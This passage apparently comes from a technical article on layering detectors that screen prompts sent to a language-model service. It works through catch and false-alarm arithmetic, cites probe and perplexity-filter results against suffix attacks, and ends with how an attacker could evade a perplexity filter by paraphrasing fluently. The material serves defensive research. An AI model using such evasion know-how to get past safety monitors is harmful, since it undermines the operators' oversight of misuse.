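The benefit of combining detectors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two detectors each catch 60 per cent of attacks at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, and a service receives a million prompts, including 1,000 attacks.

| Rule | Mistakes of the two detectors | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector only | – | 600 | 9,990 |
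| Flag if either raises an alarm | independent | 840 | 19,880 |
| Flag if either raises an alarm | identical | 600 | 9,990 |
| Flag only if both raise an alarm | independent | 360 | 100 |

Flagging a prompt when either detector raises an alarm catches more attacks but nearly doubles the false alarms. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, the operator would have to set each detector's rate to about 0.5 per cent, and each would then catch fewer attacks.

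Requiring both detectors to flag a prompt removes most false alarms but also misses more attacks. A two-stage system can reduce this loss by using a very sensitive first stage. In a million prompts containing 1,000 attacks, the first stage might catch 95 per cent of attacks with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and the second might catch 90 per cent with a 0.5 per cent rate. If their errors were independent, the system would catch 855 attacks with about 250 false alarms, and the second stage would process only 50,900 prompts. But if the first stage also wrongly flagged every harmless prompt that the second did, there would be 4,995 false alarms.

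Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attacks agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a text classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, at the same refusal rate on harmless prompts. These results support combining detectors that use different inputs, but they cover attacks about only one subject.

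Tehabsim and colleagues' results allow a similar estimate for a perplexity filter. On Llama 3, at the 1 per cent setting, the linear probe caught 41.6 per cent of attacks on average but no SAA prompts, while the filter caught every SAA prompt. Flagging a prompt when either detector flags it would raise the average to at least 49.9 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.4 per cent. Loosening the probe's threshold could not replace the filter, because the probe still caught no SAA prompts at the 5 per cent setting.

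That estimate assumes a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who learns that the service has a perplexity filter can drop the strange suffix and paraphrase the request in fluent sentences. The probe would then have to detect the request without the filter's help.
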